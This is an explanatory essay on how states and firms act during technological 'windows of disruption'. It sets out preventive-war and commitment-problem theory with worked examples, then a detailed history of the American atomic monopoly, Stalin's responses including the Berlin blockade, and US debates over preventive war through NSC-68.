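# How States and Companies Exploit Periods of Technological Upheaval

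## What a window of disruption is and why it tempts actors to move

In February 1904 Japan's leaders decided to go to war with Russia, although their chief of staff gave them only an even chance of winning, and only if they attacked at once (Fearon, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, 1995). Russia was about to finish the Trans-Siberian Railway, which Japan expected to sharply increase Russian strength. Levy lists that expected increase among the reasons for the decision (*Preventive War*, 2011).

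New technology often puts governments and companies in something like Japan's position. A railway, a bomb or a piece of software changes what they can do to one another, and for some time nobody can tell how far the change will go or who will gain the advantage. This period is a window of disruption. Some actors decide they must move before the situation settles, while others see much the same facts and wait. Political scientists have studied this choice mostly through wars, but much of their reasoning also applies to a company that fears a faster competitor.

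### The terms

A window of opportunity is a limited time in which an actor believes a move will succeed or take fewer resources than it would later. A window of vulnerability is a limited time in which an actor believes it is exposed to a rival's move. In both cases, the belief may be wrong. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera points out in *Causes of War* (1999) that the same period can be both if a state expects to fall from dominance to helplessness. Windows also differ in length. In 1914 German leaders saw a window of about three years before Russia completed its military build-up, and within it a window of a few weeks, because Germany could mobilise its army a month faster than Russia.

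An opportunistic move is an action that an actor takes because a window seems open, and that it would otherwise have delayed or not taken. It does not have to involve force.

A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and preemptively because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Japan's attack in 1904 was largely preventive. Van Evera classes Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 as preemptive, though some scholars disagree. Israeli leaders feared an imminent Arab attack and thought that whoever struck first would gain a great deal. They were right about the gain, since Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft on the first day and lost 19 of its own 197. Levy adds that a state that preempts would usually rather have no war, whereas a state that attacks preventively wants the war now because it expects a worse one later.

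A fait accompli is a quick seizure that leaves others to accept it or try to reverse it. A speaker in the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* calls Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea the classic example, in which Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. The political scientist Dan Altman collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), found that the fait accompli has become the main way states take territory.

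Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some people believe the first country to build AGI could dominate the world. Anyone who believes this sees the development of AGI as another window of disruption, and a very large one.

### Three reasons to move

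Some actors move to gain something while a lead lasts. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 partly because its own military capacity was near a peak. A company that hurries into a new market may be seeking first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from entering first.

Others move because they expect their position to get worse. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, later said his generals had told him that Germany could still fight without losing, but would not be able to in two years. Such an actor may have no great hopes for the war and still prefer it to the decline it expects if it waits.

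The remaining motive is cover, which an actor has when a rival is busy elsewhere or no clear rule forbids what the actor wants to do. The United States went to war with Britain in 1812 partly because Napoleon was tying down British forces, and Stalin hurried to take bases from Finland in 1939 while Hitler was occupied in the west. Unclear rules can also provide cover. Altman (2015) found in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, meaning an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. A state can more easily seize such places without provoking a war.

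Real cases mix these motives, and all of them contributed to Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Japan held a temporary naval lead in the Pacific, which American shipyards would erase between 1942 and 1944. An American oil embargo would leave its navy without fuel within two years. Germany had overrun France and the Netherlands and was keeping Britain busy, so all three countries' Asian colonies had little protection.

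The differences between the motives still matter because different things would stop each of them. A threat of punishment may well deter an actor that wants a gain. The same threat could confirm the fears of an actor that expects to decline, and it does little to stop one that is relying on the lack of a rule. Jack Levy draws a similar distinction in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), where he remarks that Richard Ned Lebow's 1984 study of whether states exploit windows of opportunity deals more with favourable odds than with fear of decline.

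Levy defines the preventive motive as leaders' perception that their state is losing military power relative to a rival, together with their fear of consequences such as weaker bargaining power, growing demands, and perhaps a later war on worse terms. In 1987 he argued that the motive's strength depends on how fast the state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and how good its chances are of winning now with acceptable losses. In a later survey, he added that a permanent shift in power should alarm leaders more than a temporary one, and that alliances or rearmament may offer an alternative to war. He also singled out technology because a breakthrough can raise a rival's strength in one step, and argued that a limited shift is most likely to provoke an attack when it carries the rival over an important threshold, such as acquiring nuclear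 weapons.

Levy can think of no war that the motive was sufficient to cause by itself, and he points out that Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight. Politicians also have a selfish reason to wait, since they would bear the consequences of a war now but could leave those of delay to their successors. However, psychological evidence suggests that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which would push declining states toward war.

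### Why a bargain can fail

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Fearon shows that, under broad conditions, both sides would therefore prefer some settlement to fighting. He uses the commitment problem to explain why a declining state might still attack a rising rival that is willing to make concessions. The rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no authority above states could hold it to its word.

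In an example simpler than the published models, two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If the declining state attacks today, it wins with probability 0.7, and fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1. The winner gets both prizes, so attacking is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state.

Now suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 by tomorrow. Fighting tomorrow would bring it only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the rising state can offer 0.1 then and expect it to accept. The most the rising state can hand over today is the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to the declining state, less than the 1.3 it would get by fighting today, so it fights. If its chance falls only to 0.5, tomorrow's share is 0.4, peace can be worth 1.4, and it does not fight.

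In the case that ends in war, both states could have done better. If the rising state also loses 0.1 by fighting, it expects 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and a split of 1.4 to 0.6 would leave each state 0.1 better off than war. But the declining state would have to collect 0.4 of its share tomorrow, and both states know today that the rising state will then be able to give up only 0.1.

The example assumes that each state values tomorrow as much as today, cares only about the average outcome, and knows all the numbers. It also assumes that the winner takes everything and that the cost of war falls once. These assumptions mostly simplify the arithmetic, but the assumption that the rising state dictates tomorrow's terms matters more. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the rising state promise more. It can credibly give away everything except what it could expect to gain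 by fighting. If war costs the rising state 0.1, the declining state gets 1 − (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.3 tomorrow, so peace is worth 1.3 to it in total and it is exactly indifferent between peace and war. If its power fell slightly further, it would choose war again. Peace can therefore survive a larger shift in power when the rising state can commit to giving more.

Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. For states that care about the future nearly as much as the present, this condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the probability of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. Powell applies the same rule to preemption. When striking first is a large advantage, a state that holds its fire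 shifts power toward the other side by giving it the chance to strike. Fearon doubts that this often causes a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would want to attack whatever they agreed.

These models don't require either state to be aggressive or mistaken about the other. The declining state need not even expect a later attack. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown. He thinks war can be avoided if the rising state can give up or share some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did by letting others make compensating territorial gains. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports Debs and Monteiro's argument that rivals who can see a build-up in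 full can deter it before it begins.

### When nobody knows how far power will shift

So far both states have known what would happen tomorrow, but with a new technology they usually do not. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.2 with probability q, and otherwise stays at 0.7. Its share tomorrow is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 if its chance holds, and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if it falls. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.6(1 − q) + 0.1q = 1.6 − 0.5q. War is still worth 1.3, so the declining state does better by fighting only when q is above 0.6.

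Belief in a shift therefore matters as well as the shift itself. A government that puts q at 0.7 will attack. If the true figure was 0.3, peace could have been worth 1.45, so attacking leaves the government 0.15 worse off by its own measure of gains and losses. Its rival must fight a war over strength it would probably never have had. A state can also make the opposite mistake and fail to act while a real shift goes against it.

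How well outsiders can estimate q depends on the technology. A railway is hard to hide, and an engineer can say roughly when it will open. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and measurements of what it can do are often far off. They report that analysts disagree about whether advanced AI could ever let one state destroy another's nuclear forces. James Fearon thinks that even an AI far more capable than people would find countermeasures hard to overcome. But Rendall and colleagues argue that fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis even if the fears were unjustified. This is consistent with the example, which does not require q to be correct.

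### Haste, secrecy and faits accomplis

In the example, the decision is a single calculation. Van Evera is more interested in how a window worsens the way governments behave before they decide, which he thinks can lead to wars that better diplomacy would have avoided.

A declining state wants to settle a dispute before it loses its leverage, so it rushes the talks or breaks them off. When the United States declared war in 1812, Britain was about to give way on the main American demand. In the autumn of 1941, Japan's army chief of staff told the Liaison Conference, where ministers and commanders set policy, that there was no time for four or five more days of study. A week later, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo refused to delay the decision by more than two days. As far as Van Evera can tell, the conference never seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

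A rising state, by contrast, benefits from waiting, provided that nobody attacks it first, so it hides its grievances and plans. Hitler spoke in May 1933 of securing world peace while Germany was beginning to rearm, and Britain and France put off their own rearmament. Van Evera argues that the concealment also hurt Germany, whose leaders failed to foresee American opposition partly because they had hidden the schemes that later provoked it.

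*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) links faits accomplis to the belief that conquest is easy. When people believe this, small shifts in strength seem to matter more, so windows look larger, and winning a dispute seems more important than avoiding a war. A government then acts without warning and counts on the others to give in, knowing that it cannot back down without losing face. It also has to plan in secret, so fewer people can object to a bad assumption. Germany in 1914 is an extreme example. Its generals planned to seize the Belgian fortresses at Liège by surprise as soon as mobilisation began. They kept this from the leading civilians, who were attempting a fait accompli of their own and thought they would have time to bargain.

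Van Evera thinks windows are rarely real. He examines first-move advantage, the military gain from mobilising or attacking first, and finds that it was substantial in perhaps four of the wars he discusses: the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the clash between China and the United States in 1950, and the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Leaders imagine such an advantage far more often than it exists. They tend to count the ships and aircraft they will destroy and forget the political consequences, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor, where a tactical success roused the United States to fight. *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera's 2018 lecture notes, describes windows as "common in perception, rare in reality". False windows have the same effects as real ones because leaders act on what they perceive.

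These counts are one scholar's reading of the cases and depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Van Evera looked closely at three cases: Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54. He chose them partly because the first two contained very large windows, real or perceived. He did not test whether wars cluster in periods when windows are large, which he says would require a massive data-collection effort. The cases are good evidence that leaders who see a closing window hurry, hide things and take risks, but much weaker evidence about how many leaders saw one and did nothing.

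## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In the four years between, only the United States had the weapon, and Soviet leaders were in a vulnerable position. Few informed people expected the monopoly to last. James Forrestal, the US secretary of defense, wrote to a Senate committee in 1947 that the years before another power could attack America with weapons of mass destruction "are our years of opportunity". The political scientist Mark Bell, in *The Foundations of a New World Order*, treats this letter as the fullest statement of how American officials hoped to benefit from the bomb.

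Some American officers, senators and journalists argued for a preventive attack before the Soviet Union could cross the nuclear threshold that Levy describes, but President Harry Truman demobilized most of the armed forces, which shrank from over 12 million personnel in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. American attempts to exploit the atomic lead were mostly diplomatic and commercial, and they depended on guesses about how long the lead would last.

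### How long would it last?

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and knew more than anyone about the work involved. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects three forecasts Groves made in late 1945 of how long another country would need to build one. In September he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industry, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, and probably 20.

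American industrialists encouraged Groves to believe that the Soviets were years away from a bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, one of them testified that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build one type of plant for producing bomb material, and five just to develop the barrier it used. In June 1948 Groves still maintained that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if Washington had sent them the complete blueprints on the day of victory over Japan.

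Many of the scientists gave shorter estimates. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years to build a bomb, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five, until about 1951. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". In September 1948, eleven months before the first Soviet test, the CIA put the earliest date at mid-1950 and the probable one at mid-1953.

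As Gordin points out, the people with the most access to secrets tended to predict the longest wait for a Soviet bomb, and those predictions were the least accurate. Groves had reasonable grounds for his forecast, since a shortage of uranium and a ruined industry did slow the Soviet project more than anything else. But he failed to account for Stalin's ability to deprive the civilian economy to supply the project and to strip factories from Eastern Europe. Groves also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies inside his own programme, although he knew more about them than any other forecaster did.

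Forecasters also rarely specified what they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years to understand the physics, to run a reactor, to test a bomb or to build a stockpile. People who said it in 1945 could therefore repeat it in 1947 and 1949 without feeling that they had been wrong.

The long forecasts may help explain why Washington showed so little of the haste that Van Evera found in Tokyo in 1941, since an official who expected the American lead to last until 1960 could wait to see how events developed.

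### What the bomb could do

Early expectations of the atomic bomb were high. In September 1945 the air force general Lauris Norstad (1945) circulated a study that assumed the air force's main aim was to destroy an enemy's will and capacity to resist immediately, and calculated how many bombs this would require. Groves thought the number was too high, and the United States had almost no atomic bombs at the time. The yearly stockpile totals, which the Department of Energy (1993) later declassified, fell far short of what planners wanted in the war plans that Bell cites.

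| Year | Bombs in stock (Department of Energy) | Total yield, megatons | Bombs in the war plan (Bell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 34, on 24 cities |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 133, on 70 cities |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 220, on 104 cities |

Other estimates of the stockpile are higher. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, for example, lists 6 bombs in 1945, 32 in 1947 and 235 in 1949. The estimates may differ partly because they define a bomb differently. In the spring of 1947, the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs but no complete weapon. By either count, the arsenal was tiny until 1948.

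Getting the bombs to a target was harder still. From 1946 until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, all in one group based in New Mexico, and they needed foreign airfields to reach the Soviet Union. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. These details come from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of Paul Avey's book on confrontations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit the target. Half the bombs would have fallen more than 10,100 feet away, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to do much damage to the target.

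In the same months, a Joint Chiefs of Staff committee under General Hubert Harmon was assessing the opening phase of the current plan, a series of mainly atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities over about thirty days. The committee was instructed to assume that every bomb would reach its target. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), also lists among its premises an average miss of 3,000 feet, less than a third of the distance by which LeMay's crews had missed.

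Even so, they found that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. It would temporarily cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill up to 2.7 million people, but it would not make the government surrender. Most Soviet citizens would see the bombing as proof of Soviet propaganda about foreigners and would fight harder. Soviet armies could still advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, at least until their fuel ran short.

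Harmon and colleagues nevertheless recommended using the bomb early in any war, and building the means to deliver as many bombs as possible, because nothing else could do such serious damage so quickly. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but thought nobody could firmly predict how the Soviet population would react. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that by December 1949 American planners expected to lose continental Europe and then spend years retaking it in campaigns like those of 1944–45.

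### Byrnes goes to London

In the summer of 1945, the bomb looked like a diplomatic asset. At Potsdam in July, Winston Churchill was inclined to use it as an argument in negotiations with the Russians, according to a conversation in the U.S. State Department's records. James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, thought it might let America dictate terms at the end of the war and make the Soviets "more manageable" over Eastern Europe.

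Byrnes tried this in September, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London to discuss the peace. To protect the advantage, he had begged the secretary of war just before leaving for London not to recommend that the president mention international consultation on atomic energy, by his own account in U.S. State Department minutes from October. He said that he agreed most closely with Groves and that the government did not yet know enough to discuss cooperation.

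In London, Byrnes made no threats and left the Soviets to draw their own conclusions about the bomb. They decided to stand firm, the opposite of what he wanted. Stalin thought the Americans had used the bomb on Japan partly to intimidate him, and he expected more pressure if he looked weak. Holloway describes the result as a policy of stubbornness. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, deliberately took a hard line, and the meeting ended without agreement.

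The leverage failed because nobody believed that the United States would bomb Moscow over the government of Bulgaria. By conceding, Stalin would also have given up something of substance and taught Byrnes that such pressure worked.

### Buying up the world's uranium

Groves instead tried to make the lead last longer. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to secure as much of the world's uranium as they could. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* reports that the Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo in 1944 alone, and that by 1947 Groves had put $37.5 million into an account exempt from the usual audits.

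In December 1945 Groves reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of uranium output from the countries then producing it. This figure covers only production at the time, though it is often repeated as a share of the world's known uranium. Groves's figures for uranium still in the ground were much less favorable. His side had 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more, regardless of cost, and Russia and Argentina shared the rest.

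Groves judged Russia's resources "far inferior" and thought the Soviets could exploit them only by disregarding costs completely, which they did. The geological error was to think that uranium was rare. Few people had looked for it before the war because it had little use except as a yellow pigment, and Gordin notes that the postwar search showed it to be reasonably plentiful. The Soviet Union was also better placed than most countries to start looking. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces the Soviet bomb back to a little-known radium mine in Central Asia and to the scientists who prospected for radioactive minerals there early in the twentieth century.

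The plan would have had a weakness even if uranium had been scarce. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of only about 100 tons of uranium and thorium, roughly one-fifteenth of the 1944 Congo purchase. To stop a rival, the Trust had to leave it less than that, so buying even 97 percent of the supply might not have been enough. Groves admitted that the Trust could never get everything.

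Still, the Trust was probably the most effective American move of the period. Gordin thinks the uranium shortage significantly hampered the Soviets, and Holloway reports that their first test came twenty months after their 1946 target date. Nobody can say how much of that delay the Trust caused. The Trust also gave the Americans no way to know how long their monopoly would last, and it may have made their estimates less accurate by encouraging Groves to forecast a long one.

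### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up the bomb if atomic energy came under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as delegate, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material, and would inspect all other atomic activities. Any country that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. Once these controls were working, America would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

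The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. All countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out controls, and the veto would stay. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

Fearon's commitment problem fits this dispute well. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then decided not to disarm, the Soviet Union could have done nothing about it. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. Even if both sides had kept their word, American engineers would have known how to build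 a bomb while Soviet engineers were still working it out.

It is also unclear how much either government wanted a deal. Byrnes and Groves had opposed early talks, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the American plan.

### What Stalin tried, and what he left alone

Stalin signed that order on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and put Lavrentiy Beria, his police chief, in charge. He told his scientists that the bomb would "remove the great danger from us". In public he was dismissive, saying in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. Avey argues that this was a pose meant to persuade the Americans that threats would not work. According to Gromyko, the General Staff privately worried that even ten or fifteen bombs could wreck the main Soviet cities.

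While he waited, Stalin pushed in several places and stopped when he met resistance. In August 1945 he asked for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and before the end of the month the Soviet military had forbidden its ships and aircraft to go near the island of Hokkaido. Soviet troops stayed in Iran after the agreed withdrawal date of 2 March 1946, but they left by May, after Iran had appealed to the United Nations with American support. The troops did not return when Iran later went back on an oil agreement with Moscow. In August 1946 the Soviet Union demanded changes to the treaty on the Turkish Straits, the passage between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and moved modest forces into the region. Turkey refused with British and American backing, and the Soviet Union let the demand drop.

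Truman's claim, after he left office, that a nuclear threat had driven the Soviets out of Iran is doubtful. Holloway finds that Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, and the United States had fewer than ten bombs in early 1946. At most the bomb was in the background, as it had been in London. The different outcome probably has more to do with the stakes, since Stalin could leave Iran without losing anything he already held, whereas the London talks concerned countries that his army occupied.

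### Why Stalin blockaded Berlin before he had a bomb

Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, and American, British and French troops occupied its western half. On 19 June 1948 the Soviets stopped road traffic to the city from the west, and five days later they stopped rail and river traffic too. The blockade was Stalin's boldest move during the monopoly. Avey finds it puzzling, because the Soviets were building their own bomb and Stalin could have waited until he had one to confront the Americans.

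Stalin probably confronted the Western powers before he had a bomb because they were about to create a West German state. A bomb could later deter an attack, but it could not undo a state that already existed. On 1 June 1948 the Western powers had agreed to create that state and tie it to Western Europe, and on 18 June they announced a new currency for their zones. Soviet officials had been warning since 1947 that western Germany's resources would go to a hostile bloc. On 3 August Stalin told the Western ambassadors that if they went ahead with a German government, he would face a fait accompli and have nothing left to discuss.

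Stalin also did not know how long he would have to wait for the bomb. Holloway's figure for the delay puts the original target at about the start of 1948, so by June 1948 the bomb was already some six months late. A single test would not have given him an arsenal either. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December. The West German state was founded in May 1949. Waiting improved Stalin's position in weapons but weakened it in Germany, where he thought he could not accept a defeat.

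Stalin was careful in how he blockaded Berlin. The Soviets had harassed traffic for months beforehand, which let them see how the Americans would react. They did not prepare an attack. Once the airlift began, they did not jam its radar, and their officers kept working beside Western ones in the centre that managed the air routes. The blockade was incomplete even on the ground, and an American intelligence office noted in October 1948 that trade with the east still met most of the western sectors' needs. Any fighting would have had to start with the Americans forcing their way across Soviet-held territory.

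The Americans didn't shoot either. The Joint Chiefs thought a war over Berlin would be imprudent and urged civilian leaders to consider withdrawing from the city. Truman chose the airlift, which made over 200,000 flights in eleven months. He also agreed to a British request for a show of force, and on 15 July the government announced that it would send sixty B-29s, the type of bomber used at Hiroshima, to Britain. These aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, though Bell notes that officials described them as atomic-capable.

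Avey thinks the Soviets probably knew this, and that it made little difference. They already assumed that America would use the bomb if war broke out. The Politburo had approved new air defences, mainly for Moscow, on 30 June, before any of the B-29s arrived. Soviet behaviour did not change when the bombers arrived.

Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949 in return for a meeting of foreign ministers. He had not prevented the creation of a West German state, and he had given the Western powers the clear acknowledgement of their right of access to the city that they had struggled to get before 1948.

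### Did the monopoly make Moscow cautious?

*Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019) offers a general theory that would explain this mixture of boldness and care. A state without nuclear weapons can challenge one that has them, as long as its opponent would lose more than it gained from a nuclear strike. Surprisingly, strong challengers have to be much more careful than weak ones, because they could do serious harm with conventional forces and so give their opponent more reason to use the bomb. In 1948 the Soviet army had an estimated 175 divisions, while the Americans had the equivalent of two in Germany. By this reasoning, Stalin could put pressure on Berlin but could not risk a fight for it.

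The Soviet record is consistent with the bomb having made Stalin cautious, but he had plenty of other reasons for caution. His country was in ruins, and American factories could outproduce his in a long war. In Greece, he held the local communists back because he accepted that the West was dominant there. Avey concedes that the bomb was one influence among several, and that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a possible American nuclear response when they planned the Berlin blockade. The closest evidence is the Politburo's decision on air defence, taken six days after the last railway closed. One historian he cites thinks that fear of an atomic attack probably prompted it.

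Holloway argues that the bomb made the Soviets more restrained in using force but also less willing to compromise, because they feared looking easy to intimidate. This accounts for Soviet behavior in both London and Iran. The monopoly was therefore much better at deterring Soviet military advances than at securing diplomatic agreements.

### What the monopoly bought

Bell's theory of nuclear opportunism holds that a state uses nuclear weapons to pursue the aims it already has, which depend on its situation. If it is at war or under serious threat, it uses them against its enemy. If it depends on a stronger ally, it uses them to gain independence. If it is secure and growing stronger, as America was after 1945, it uses them to extend its influence and support its friends.

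The sequence of events supports Bell up to a point. American leaders wanted Japan's surrender before they had the bomb, and used the bomb to get it. Defence officials began planning a worldwide network of bases in 1943, and the Allies agreed on new institutions for the world economy at Bretton Woods in 1944, so neither ambition came from the bomb. Bell argues that the bomb made such ambitions affordable, because a few dozen bombs could replace the divisions that Truman was sending home. Forrestal made a similar argument at the time, calling low military spending a "calculated risk" that freed money for European recovery and counting the bomb among the advantages that offset that risk. The Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe, cost about $130 billion in 2016 dollars.

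Bell did not expect a secure, rising America to act aggressively, but from 1948 it ran covert operations to weaken Soviet control inside the eastern bloc. He also stops short of labelling most postwar policies as expansion, aggression or defence, because the same air base could count as any of the three. That is honest, but it makes his theory harder to refute in this case. Bell argues that without the bomb, America would have had to give up either demobilisation or its new position abroad. Soldiers were rioting to be sent home in January 1946, and Congress was reluctant to pay for a large army. But America might instead have kept its commitments and hoped that nobody tested them, which is fairly close to what it did in 1947, when it had only thirteen bombs.

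It is harder to know whether the bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, warns that explaining why a war did not happen is a "methodological nightmare", and in this case neither government expected the other to start one soon. The bomb clearly gave American leaders the confidence to make promises to allies, but that confidence did not depend on the monopoly alone. Of the alliance treaties that Bell lists, only the North Atlantic Treaty predates the first Soviet atomic test, and only by four months. The rest, with Japan, Australia, South Korea and others, came after America had lost its monopoly but while it still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union.

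## The end of the monopoly and the missile gap, 1949–1962

Early in September 1949 an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, and on the 23rd Truman told the public. The test came more than a decade earlier than Groves had predicted to the Senate. The United States would keep a large lead in bombs for years, but the test made clear that the lead would shrink. American officers had been arguing since 1945 about whether to fight while they were ahead, and the argument now became more urgent.

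### The case for striking first

In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, Gentile (2000) traces the idea of preventive war to the belief that no defence could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy the enemy's aircraft and bases before they could be used. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of the official American survey of the bombing of Japan, argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force is self-defence. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped direct the same survey, urged a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons in a classified memo to a navy board.

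A version of the proposal reached Truman. In 1947 a board under Karl Compton, the president of MIT, reported on the atomic tests at Bikini. The board wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes" about what counts as aggression, so that its forces could attack before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs put brackets around the paragraphs proposing this and told Truman that the decision was political and therefore his. Forrestal explained that the change would involve a law making it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

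Gentile counts all of this as preventive war, which stretches the term. Much of what the Compton board wanted would be preemptive, since it concerned an enemy preparing to strike. Under Anderson's much broader definition, the Soviet Union would have given grounds for an attack as soon as it had a serious bomber force, whether or not it planned to use it.

Some civilians held similar views. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for a while that the West should threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. They thought a war between two atomic powers was likely, and that a war with only one would be much less terrible.

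### "Aggressors for peace"

The argument became public on 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, spoke in Boston to an audience of 100,000, according to Time magazine. He said that the American revolutionaries had started a war for freedom, and that Americans should now be willing to pay any price for peace, even that of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and become "aggressors for peace".

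The State Department quickly disowned the speech. On 1 September Truman said in a broadcast that the United States did not believe in preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators. Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, had meanwhile told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed him. Matthews stayed in office until the following summer, when Truman sent him to Ireland as ambassador.

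Many members of the public agreed with Matthews. A man in New York sent him the lyrics of a marching song, which supplied the title of *What Are We Waiting For*, a historical account of the controversy. The account attributes much of this enthusiasm to ignorance. People thought the bomb would guarantee victory, did not know how few the country had, and could not understand why officials hesitated. Officials could hardly correct them, since Truman withheld the exact size of the arsenal even from his own war planners (Njolstad 1994, *In Search of Superiority*).

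### NSC-68 and the year of danger

By the time Matthews spoke, a secret review had already considered and rejected preventive war. Truman had ordered the review in January 1950, on the day he backed work on the hydrogen bomb. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the drafting. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, compared four courses: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength.

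Nitze's team thought there was a "powerful argument" for war, which was that free countries might never mobilise properly without one. But they estimated that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Eurasia. The long war that followed would ruin Western Europe. A surprise attack would also be "repugnant to many Americans" and to even more Europeans, so even if America won, it would struggle to build a stable order afterwards.

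Nitze's team would allow a preemptive attack, made in answer to a blow that was on its way or about to come, and they thought the military advantage of striking first was growing. Levy cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who judged that since 1945 a preventive war had nearly always been very improbable, and a preemptive one much less so. The team's distinction between the two in 1950 is an early sign of the reason.

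The team also warned that a "disastrous situation" might arise in 1954 under existing programmes. According to the National Security Council's record of the paper's conclusions, the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack within four or five years. The team expected the American lead to discourage Soviet aggression until then, and wanted to use that time to rearm. Like Anderson, they believed the lead was temporary, but they favoured internal recovery, the alternative that Levy thinks a declining state may prefer when the immediate threat is not too great.

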